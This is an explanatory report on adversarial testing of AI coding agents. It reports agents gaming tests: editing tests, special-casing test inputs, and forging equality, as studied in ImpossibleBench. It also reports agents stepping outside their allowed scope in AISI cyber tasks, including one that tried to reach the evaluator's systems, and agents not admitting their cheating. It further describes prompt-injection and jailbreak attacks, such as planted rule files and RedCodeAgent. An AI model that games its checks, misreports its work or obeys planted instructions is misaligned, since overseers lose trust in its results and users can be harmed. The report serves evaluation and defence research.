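# Adversarial evaluation of AI coding agents: programme design, contamination control and grader calibration

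## How coding agents are tested and graded

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a task. Developers and outside evaluators usually test these agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic grading. They mostly publish a single figure, the percentage of tasks the agent solved.

Adversarial evaluators are suspicious of that figure. They attack the agent to see how it behaves, search the benchmark for faults, and consider whether the agent found the answer somewhere or influenced its own score. Their methods build on the ordinary test, which this section describes first.

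### One task from issue to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), one of the most popular of these benchmarks, draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in 12 open-source Python projects. It kept only pull requests that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests.

The researchers built each task from a pull request of this kind. The text of the issue became the assignment, and the repository as it stood before the fix became the starting point. The accepted change's edits to test files became the tests for the task, and its remaining edits became the gold patch, the human-written reference solution.

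Running the tests once before applying the gold patch and once after shows which ones matter. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a fail-to-pass test, which shows whether a patch has fixed the issue. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass or regression test, which shows whether a patch has broken something that used to work. The median task has 51 regression tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so judging whether a bug is fixed often depends on a single test.

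The task sphinx-8713, for example, comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that one of its extensions formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The issue included the suspect code and examples that reproduced the error. A model attempting the task receives the text of the issue and the old repository. It does not receive the tests that decide the mark, so these are called hidden tests.

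A current agent would work through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, runs the task and collects the result. The agent would search the files, try out changes and run code. The full log of its messages, commands and outputs is called the transcript. The published Sphinx attempt is older and simpler. Jimenez and colleagues gave SWE-Llama, a model they had trained, the contents of the files that the gold patch edits, and it wrote one patch without running anything. The patch changed the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, whereas the gold patch checks the setting first.

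The harness then grades the patch automatically. It restores the old repository, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the submitted patch and runs the tests. One test checks the documentation that Sphinx produces when the setting is off. SWE-Llama's patch gave the wrong output on that test, so the verdict was "not resolved".

The grader is whatever decides whether an attempt passes. In SWE-bench, it is the test suite and a rule that every fail-to-pass test and every listed regression test must pass, with a missing test counted as a failure. Near misses score zero, although Jimenez and colleagues give them names, such as "partially resolved" for a patch that breaks nothing but passes only some of the fail-to-pass tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a later benchmark that requires larger changes, applies the same all-or-nothing rule.

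Other evaluations use a second language model or human reviewers as judges. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares these options with code-based checks, which are fast, cheap and repeatable but can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model judges handle varied answers better, but their verdicts can change from run to run and need checking against human ones. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

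The grader receives very little information. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a submission consists of the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. Any record of how the agent got the patch is in the transcript, which the tests don't use. A fix therefore gets the same mark whether the agent worked it out or copied it from the internet.

A benchmark score reflects both the model and the harness, which is the software around the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on the leaderboard of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, says that performance on SWE-bench Verified depends as much on the harness as on the model's own ability. A published score is hard to interpret without a description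 of the harness.

### Three activities called adversarial

An evaluator can attack an agent to test whether it can be made to cause harm. For example, the evaluator might hide an instruction to leak a password in a file that the agent will read, or simply ask the agent to write malicious software. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. A high coding score does not show that an agent resists attacks, because an agent could resolve every task in SWE-bench and still obey the hidden instruction.

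An evaluator can also attack the benchmark itself to test whether the score measures what its publisher claims. The evaluator looks for ways to pass without doing the work, and for correct work that fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had screened for fairness. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over as many as 15 turns to see whether they could recite the tasks and their gold patches from memory. This tested the assumption that the benchmark's problems were new to the models being scored.

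Finally, the agent can undermine the evaluation by getting its mark without doing the task. The US standards agency NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models, lists cases that several evaluators have reported, including agents that modified the tests and agents that searched a repository's history for the later state of the code. NIST's definition of cheating depends on what the evaluator intended the task to measure, not on whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have understood an implicit one.

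That definition is practical because an evaluator can rule a result invalid without first establishing whether the model acted deliberately. Its drawback is that it groups an agent that deliberately forges a result with one that happens to find a solution while reading old commits. The difference does not matter for the score, but it matters a great deal for a judgement about the agent's character. NIST adds that loopholes distort comparisons between models, since they penalise the model that keeps closer to the intent of the instructions.

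The same flaw can be relevant to more than one of these activities. If a task's repository still contains the commit that fixes the bug, an evaluator attacking the benchmark can find this flaw before any agent runs. If an agent reads the commit and copies the fix, the flaw also affects its score. Removing the commit does not test how the agent would treat a malicious instruction. Readers of a report that describes an evaluation only as "adversarially tested" cannot tell which of these activities took place.

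### Right and wrong verdicts

In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the stated aim is that a failed task should reflect a real limitation of the model and a passed one a complete and valid solution. Either verdict can miss that aim. Setting what the patch really does against what the grader decides gives four cases:

| | The patch solves the task | The patch does not solve the task |
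|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes it** | Correct pass | False pass |
| **Grader fails it** | False fail | Correct fail |

Two rates describe the grader. Sensitivity is the share of correct solutions that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong solutions that it fails:

sensitivity = correct passes ÷ (correct passes + false fails)

specificity = correct fails ÷ (correct fails + false passes)

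An invented example shows why a grader needs both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are correct, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It passes 54 of the correct attempts and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so the reported score is 62%. This is close to the true 60% only because the 6 false fails and 8 false passes nearly cancel. If the same grader scores a weaker agent with 10 correct attempts out of 100, it passes 9 of those and 18 of the 90 wrong ones. The reported score is then 27%, almost three times the true one.

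Measuring these rates requires a calibration set, a collection of attempts whose correct verdicts are already known. Building a SWE-bench task provides only a start, by confirming that the untouched repository fails and the gold patch passes. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* explains that the official software accepts the gold patch as a submission, so evaluators can repeat the second check at any time. This check catches tasks that nobody could pass. It doesn't test whether the grader accepts correct patches that differ from the gold patch or rejects patches that are nearly right, which are the cases where graders make mistakes.

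A pass can mislead in four ways:

- Memory: the model met the task or its solution in training and reproduces what it remembers.
- Lookup: the agent finds the solution during the run, as when some models copied fixes from commit histories in SWE-Bench Pro, which led the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to drop that test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.
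- Tampering: the agent changes, forges or reads the check that marks its work.
- Weak test: nobody has interfered with the tests, but they check too little, and an incomplete fix gets through.

A fail can mislead in three:

- Over-strict test: the test insists on a detail that a correct solution need not share, such as the function name `get_annotation` in the task pylint-4551, which the issue never mentions.
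- Missing requirement: the tests cover behaviour that the assignment leaves out, as in sympy-18199, where the original change fixed three issues and the task describes one.
- Broken environment: a wrong Python version or a faulty installation makes tests fail whatever the patch contains.

These causes overlap in practice. One scikit-learn task that OpenAI examined came from a user's question about a `copy` parameter that the library ignored. The hidden test required a deprecation warning, which the user had not requested, in the exact words the maintainers chose in a later discussion. An agent could fix the behaviour sensibly and still have almost no chance of passing. A sympy task from the same review was simple and fair. The issue described a function that crashed on a particular expression, and the test checked that the function now returned the right value for it.

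Environment faults are easy to overlook in a results file. SWE-bench separately counts likely infrastructure failures and failures that either the environment or the patch could have caused, but it still includes both in the ordinary totals. An evaluator who divides resolved tasks by all tasks therefore counts a container that never started as the agent's failure. The task itself can also be at fault. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model.

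Passes that come from memory or lookup differ from other misleading passes because the patch may be correct. A correct patch belongs in the table's "correct pass" cell, and even a flawless grader would accept it. The pass is misleading when it is taken as evidence that the agent can solve a new problem. Better tests cannot fix this, so an evaluation needs contamination controls as well as a good grader. Tampering is a different problem because an agent that rewrites the tests has replaced the original grader, and a specificity measured on honest attempts describes only the original.

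Flawed tests can also give an advantage to models that have seen the answer in training. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the assignment does not explicitly request. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task included the fact that Django had introduced such a parameter around that version. A model without this information would probably have failed, even if it did everything the assignment explicitly asked. Comparing the two models on this task would mostly have measured what was in their training data.

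Which errors matter most depends on who uses the score. OpenAI says that such results inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding what safeguards they need. For that purpose the false fail is the more worrying error, because it makes a capable model look harmless. OpenAI raised this concern in 2024, when it found that SWE-bench systematically underestimated what models could do. A company choosing an agent to maintain its software should worry more about false passes and remembered answers, because it will be paying for an ability that may not carry over to its own code. OpenAI later found defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then found defective tasks there too and withdrew the recommendation.

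## Attacks on the agent through hostile inputs and harmful requests

An attack on a coding agent can come from an outsider who plants instructions in text the agent will read, or from a user who asks for something harmful. Evaluators test these cases separately because the agent should ignore planted instructions and finish its user's work, but should refuse a harmful request. Agents sometimes overstep without any attacker, and evaluators need a different kind of task to detect that.

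### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

Security researchers call the outsider's attack indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking. It works because the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any file the agent opens all reach the model as one input. That input has no dependable boundary between instructions and data, so a sentence in a bug report can work as an instruction.

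Coding agents read a lot of text that strangers can write, including issues, configuration and test files, package documentation and tool output. Rule files such as AGENTS.md are an especially direct route for attacks, because developers write them for agents to obey. Attackers already use these routes, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes 43 real attacks found on GitHub. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the vendor Ox Security found planted instructions or poisoned tools in 26% of the agent skills (add-on instructions for agents) that it had flagged as suspicious. This figure covers only flagged skills, so it does not measure how common such attacks are overall.

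In a test, the evaluator plays the outsider and normally controls only one of these texts. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that might contain a repository, a command line and some fake passwords. Each scenario pairs an honest user's task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants done. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* follows this design. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was a general assistant, but one of the injection tasks CAISI added applies directly to coding agents. In that task, CAISI gave the agent a command line in a Linux container and tried to make it download and run a program from an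 untrusted address. Other new tasks involved stealing a user's files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three kinds of attack.

The best evidence that an attack succeeded is a change in the sandbox. If the attacker wants a program to run, the evaluator can supply a harmless one that leaves a trace and then check for the trace. Researchers at the vendor Forever Security took a similar approach in most of the tests described in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), replacing the malware with a program that only opens a calculator. A trace shows that the program ran, so no one has to judge from the transcript whether the agent meant what it wrote or whether its command worked.

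Some tests do not carry out the model's actions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed the 43 attacks against five models with mock tools and collected one response per attack. This method can show that a model tried to send data to an attacker, but not whether a permission prompt or a network rule would have stopped it. Claude Opus 5.5 returned nothing in 22 of the 43 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. Counting those runs as resisted attacks would make the models look safer than the evidence allows.

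### Harmful requests from the user

A malicious user has far more access than an outsider, because the user writes the whole prompt and can reword it after a refusal. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) automates such a user and assumes that the agent under attack runs code without a person approving each step.

The attacking program is an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. It sends a harmful request to the target, receives a report of what happened and rewrites the request if the attack failed. Four of its five rewriting tools are published jailbreak methods, which alter a prompt to make a refusal less likely. The fifth expresses the harmful operation in different code with the same effect, since an agent that rejects a familiar deletion command may accept an unfamiliar one. The program also stores successful attacks and retrieves the three most relevant before each new case, favouring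 short ones.

The main test set, RedCode-Exec, has 810 requests covering 27 risks, such as deleting sensitive files. The target runs its code in a Docker container, and a script written for each risk inspects the result. If the request was to delete a file, the script checks whether the file is still there. Each run counts as a refusal, a failed execution or a successful attack.

| Target agent | Plain request: succeeded | Plain request: refused | RedCodeAgent: succeeded | RedCodeAgent: refused |
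|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5% | 14.7% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| ReAct | 56.7% | 11.4% | 75.9% | 3.0% |
| MetaGPT | 25.0% | 2.5% | 45.6% | 0.1% |
| Cursor | 62.6% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 4.1% |
| Codeium | 61.0% | 5.9% | 69.9% | 4.3% |

The first three targets are research systems and the last two are commercial assistants. MetaGPT shows why the scripts matter, since it refused only 2.5% of the plain requests but carried out only 25%. In nearly three-quarters of cases, it neither refused nor did the damage. It therefore ranks as the least safe of the five by refusals but the safest by damage done. Neither ranking is quite right, because an agent that tries to delete a file and fails may succeed with a better model.

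Execution checks also showed that all four older jailbreak methods did worse than the plain request when used alone on OpenCodeInterpreter, with success rates between 29.3% and 54.7%. Guo and colleagues argue that this is because, unlike in chat, the altered prompt has to lead to working code as well as avoid a refusal.

RedCodeAgent has an advantage in the comparison with plain requests because it can take up to 35 steps and learns why each attempt failed. To make the comparison fairer, Guo and colleagues gave the older methods up to three rounds of rewriting and three queries. The best of them reached 59.1% on OpenCodeInterpreter, still well below RedCodeAgent's 72.5%. Since 91.1% of RedCodeAgent's successes took four steps or fewer, its extra steps probably explain only part of the gap. It also succeeded against OpenCodeInterpreter in 82 cases where every other method had failed.

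The evidence from the study's other two test sets is weaker. A language model judged the replies to the 160 requests to write malware, and keyword matching classified the replies to 182 requests from the RMCbench set. In the RMCbench results, the success and refusal rates add up to 100% for every method, so apparently any reply that did not look like a refusal counted as a successful attack, whether or not the code worked.

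A refusal test also needs legitimate requests, because an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic describes testing Claude Code, its coding agent, on 61 malicious prompts and 61 legitimate ones about sensitive subjects such as network scanning. It ran each prompt ten times. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the malicious prompts and helped with 99.8% of the legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious prompts, 92.4%, but helped with only 91.6% of the legitimate ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed refusal would cause.

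A single "agentic safety" score would hide the fact that a model can get better at resisting planted instructions while getting worse at refusing malicious requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation, but the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models tested.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

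Four measures describe the outcome of these attacks:

- Attack success rate: the share of attacks that succeed, usually counted over single attempts.
- Success within k attempts: the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- Task success without attack: the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Task success under attack: the share that it completes with the attack present. A hijacked agent may complete the user's task as well as the attacker's, so a report should state whether such a run counts.

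The task success measures apply to prompt injection, where the user has a legitimate task for the agent. An agent that stops whenever it finds suspicious text will have a low attack success rate, but anyone who can post an issue can stop its work. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 30% under attack has a serious problem even if no attacker obtains a password from it.

Success within k attempts depends on how the risk is spread across tasks. If each attempt on a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

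1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success per try against an agent on every task. With 25 tries, the chance of at least one success on a task is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. For a second agent, suppose the chance per try is zero on half the tasks and 20% on the other half. The average for a single try is still 10%, but after 25 tries the attacker has succeeded on almost all of the vulnerable tasks (99.6%) and none of the others, or about 50% overall. The published single-try average would be the same for both agents. If the evaluator also reported which tasks were vulnerable, the second agent's owner could restrict it to the safe ones.

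Published results show that the chance of a successful attack varies between cases. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. When CAISI repeated attacks on five injection tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost 100% if each task had the same 57% chance of success on every independent attempt.

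Averages also mix minor harms with serious ones. One of those five tasks was to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient. Another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. CAISI found a low success rate for large-scale data theft and a high one for running a malicious script, which can enable many further attacks. It recommends reporting each task separately so that an average does not hide a rare but very damaging attack.

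### Fixed attack lists and adaptive attackers

The quickest way to test an agent is to run a published list of attacks against it. The results are repeatable and can be compared between models, but developers can train their models to resist the listed attacks, and a real attacker will try others.

CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest attack in AgentDojo's existing set succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office-workspace tasks and measured success on others that they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

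Testing on held-out tasks showed that the attackers had found a weakness in the model, not just a trick for one task. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which they were not designed for. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about an agent's environment.

Like these red-teamers, an adaptive attacker tries an attack, sees how the agent responds, changes the attack and tries again. Software can automate this loop. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes a program that evolves malicious text for rule files to make agents use packages that do not exist. An attacker could then publish a package under the invented name. The paper reports high success rates and finds that leading detection methods do not reliably identify the altered files. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection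 Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed 78 studies and concluded that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences. The studies date back to 2021, so that figure is a better summary of past research than of how vulnerable any current product is.

An agent that resists every attempt by one attacker may still be vulnerable to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment without extra safeguards. The Opus 5 card reports that attacks on Opus 4.8, which came between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, succeeded 17.4% of the time in coding environments when the model ran without extended thinking (reasoning before it answers). The tests may have differed in ways other than the attacker, so these figures don't prove that Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable than Opus 4.6. They are still a good reason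 to check which attacker was used before relying on a report of zero successful attacks.

Adaptive tests may be too harsh for a company's private system, but this is less of a concern for a coding agent on general sale. Anthropic calls its own threat model deliberately permissive, because the attacker practises on the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. If the agent is on general sale, however, an attacker can buy a copy and practise unobserved before planting anything. CAISI found that attacks transferred between environments, which also suggests that such practice would help.

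Defenders may have to accept some remaining risk from prompt injection. OpenAI conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Results for current coding agents

Anthropic's coding test uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human guidance. Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic runs the test with and without probes, which inspect the output of tools for planted instructions before the model acts on it. These are the results for models using extended thinking:

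| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios with a success, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

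Opus 5 is much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8. Even so, its 0.56% attack success rate amounts to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, and at least one attack succeeded in a third of the scenarios. For Mythos 5, the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11 when the probes were on. The probes have no obvious way of helping an attacker, so this rise is probably chance, and small differences between the other counts may be too.

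The test also has a limitation that favours the models. Gray Swan's attacker learned on these scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it on the new ones, so it is adapted to the scenarios but not to Opus 5. CAISI got its jump from 11% to 81% by developing attacks for the exact model under test, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 might do considerably better than 0.56%.

Anthropic compares its models with other companies' models on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools, and its 1,130 attacks come from a public competition. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeds 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other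 companies' public services may have had some. However, the benchmark has the usual weakness of a fixed list of attacks, and Anthropic, whose model ranked first, published the result itself.

The harness affects resistance to attack as well as coding scores. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports attacks through poisoned repositories on several combinations of model and harness. In one task, the user asked the agent to run a project's tests, and the attacker had tampered with a test file. With the plainest wording of the request, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of runs when GPT-5.4 worked in OpenAI's Codex harness, but in only 11.8% when the same model worked in the OpenCode harness. It succeeded in 12.5% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The agents seldom alerted the user. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, for example, the attack succeeded in 45.0% of runs and the agent alerted the user in 2.5%.

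The user's phrasing may also affect whether an attack succeeds. On the project-setup task, the attack success rate against Codex with GPT-5.4 ranged from 17.5% for a terse request to 37.5% for a vague one full of typing errors. Each figure comes from about 40 runs, so the difference is between roughly 7 successes and 15, and some of it could be due to chance. The gap between Codex and OpenCode on the test-running task is probably too wide to be due to chance.

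Attacks on finished products have produced much higher success rates than Anthropic's coding test. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports 314 attacks on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with success rates between 41% and 84%, but the attacks used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4. The more recent Forever Security tests examined what happens when a website saves a malicious rule file to a user's Downloads folder, which it can do without permission, and the user later opens an agent in that folder. Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code was harder to fool, but in about half the attempts it redirected its own traffic to the attacker's server, which exposed the user's login token.

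These figures do not contradict Anthropic's 0.56%. Each file in the Forever Security tests targeted a particular product and was placed where the agent looks for legitimate instructions, whereas a rate like Anthropic's averages over thousands of attempts in many scenarios. The Codex file came from a real attacker and was found on a customer's computer. The researchers wrote the Claude Code file themselves, inspired by the attacker's. Forever Security sells software that blocks such attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results. Still, a successful login with a stolen token is hard to dispute, and Help Net Security reports that the researchers took over an account this way.

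The ordinary attacks that people have left on GitHub are weaker. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* tested five models, and four resisted them. The fifth, a small and fast model, complied in about one case in five, most often when it was sorting new issues and the attacker had included a fake verdict written to look like the agent's own. In one case it sent a request to the attacker's server and printed the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords. Removing hidden comments from the text stopped every successful attack, but it also removed the hidden instructions that projects include for legitimate reasons. Small models are cheap and quick, which makes them the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. The agents that read the most text from strangers may therefore well be the easiest to hijack.

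## Tasks that cannot be passed honestly

A coding agent can break its instructions even when nobody is attacking it, because that is the quickest or only way to finish a task. An ordinary benchmark scores such a pass the same as an honest one, so some evaluators set tasks that cannot be passed honestly. A pass on one of these tasks is evidence that the agent broke its instructions.

### Tests that contradict the assignment

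In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks of this kind from 349 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 103 in LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithmic problems. They left each assignment unchanged and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to make two impossible versions of every task.

In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong. For example, one assignment is to write a function that counts certain integers within a range. The correct count for the range 10 to 20 is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second test contradicts it, so the same function call would have to return, say, both 4 and 5.

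The researchers checked the SWE-bench alterations by running the new tests on the gold patch and on the untouched repository, both of which should fail. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off and 3.4% of conflicting alterations that let either one pass. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no reference solutions.

This check shows that the gold patch fails, but not that every faithful solution does. One of the paper's examples, from the astronomy library astropy, has this weakness. The task requires an error message that names the missing attribute, not the property that tried to read it. The altered test checks only that both names appear somewhere in the message, so an honest programmer could pass it by mentioning both. Some of the passes counted as cheating may therefore be honest, though flaws like this are unlikely to explain rates of 50% or more.

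In the main SWE-bench runs, the agent can read and edit the tests. It can submit up to ten times and gets a report of the failed tests after each submission. The agent is instructed not to change the tests and, if a test contradicts the assignment, to stop and explain the problem instead of writing code to pass the test. The cheating rate is the share of tasks the agent passes anyway, and the ideal is zero.

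| Model | One-off SWE-bench tasks | Conflicting SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
| o3 | 39% | 49% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated 70% of the time on the one-off tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated 48% of the time. These models date from 2025, so the figures are better evidence of how well the method works than of how the agents now on sale behave.

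GPT-5 passed 3 of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9%), compared with 76% on SWE-bench. The harness may explain part of the difference. The agent had a command line and an editor in the SWE-bench runs, but in the LiveCodeBench runs it had no tools and could not edit the tests.

The models also cheated in different ways on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 did that too, but they also wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer it required, code that counted calls so it could return a different result for the same input the second time, and objects that compared as equal to anything. An evaluator who checks only whether the test files have changed would miss these other methods.

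### How the conditions change the rate

Prompt wording can greatly change how often agents cheat. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strict prompt, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so a pass might only show which of two incompatible instructions the agent followed. But rates were still above 85% with a version that didn't tell the agent to pass the tests, so the conflicting instructions cannot be the main cause. Wording mattered less on the larger conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

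Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on impossible tasks almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original benchmark. The few remaining passes mostly came from code written to accommodate unexpected tests, which is hard to call cheating. Making the tests read-only instead restored scores on the original benchmark. This worked well against cheating by Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it did nothing to stop an agent from writing code that recognises a test.

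Repeated submissions had a smaller effect. Averaged over the models, they raised the pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

In the most revealing variation, Zhong and colleagues let the agent submit a fixed phrase to request human help, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's fell much less. The prompt in the main runs included an instruction to stop if the agent found a bad test, but the harness kept returning failed submissions and prompting the agent to try again. Much of GPT-5's cheating in those runs therefore seems to have depended on the lack of an accepted way to give up. Companies can easily give their agents this option, and evaluators who report a cheating rate should say whether the agent had it.

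The models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks. The researchers suggest this is because even a shortcut takes longer to find in a complicated codebase.

These runs also provide a calibration set for monitors, the models that read transcripts to look for cheating. Two Claude monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the agent kept a deprecated option in force, as the test required but contrary to the assignment, and described this as backward compatibility.

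### A cap above zero

An agent that notices a direct contradiction may realise that the task is a trap. CapCode is less conspicuous because it uses randomised tests to cap the score an agent can earn honestly, so a score above the cap is a sign of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* amounts to the special case where the cap is zero.

Suppose each task has a hidden test whose expected answer depends on a coin toss that the assignment does not reveal. A perfect honest solution passes half the time, so the cap is 50%. An agent can do better in the long run only by finding out what the test expects or by interfering with the test. Remembering an old answer does not help if the evaluator tosses the coin again for every run.

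An honest agent can still score above the cap by chance. With 200 such tasks, the standard deviation of a perfect agent's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A score of 53% would therefore be weak evidence of cheating, but a score of 60% or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

A score below the cap does not clear the agent. If an agent cheats on a share h of the tasks and honestly solves a share s of the rest, and the cap is c, its expected score is

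h + (1 − h) × s × c

For an agent that can honestly solve 60% of the tasks, with a cap of 50%, the expected score is 0.3 + 0.7h, where h is the share of tasks on which it cheats. The agent could cheat on more than a quarter of the tasks before its expected score passed 50%. A capped test therefore detects cheating most easily in strong agents. A score above the cap shows only that the agent cheated somewhere, so the evaluator has to read the transcripts to find out where.

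### Prohibited shortcuts in cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for similar behaviour in tasks that were supposed to be solvable, without prompting the models to cheat. In its cyber evaluations, an agent must find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system, by legitimate hacking within a defined scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it falls outside that scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut.

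All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in at least some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. That would be 67 runs, based on the 475 per model reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

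AISI's figures are rates of attempted cheating, whereas *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful attempts. AISI used a monitor model to find attempts in the transcripts, and it calls the results lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. They are lower bounds only if the monitor also raises few false alarms, and AISI revised it several times to try to reduce these.

More capable models did not cheat more often in this analysis. *ImpossibleBench* had found that they tended to, although the newer Claude models it tested cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Both results fit AISI's view that cheating depends on training as well as capability.

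Asking the models did not reliably reveal attempted cheating, because they did not consistently admit to it. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

The most extreme case came from a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

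### Live targets and a simulated repeat

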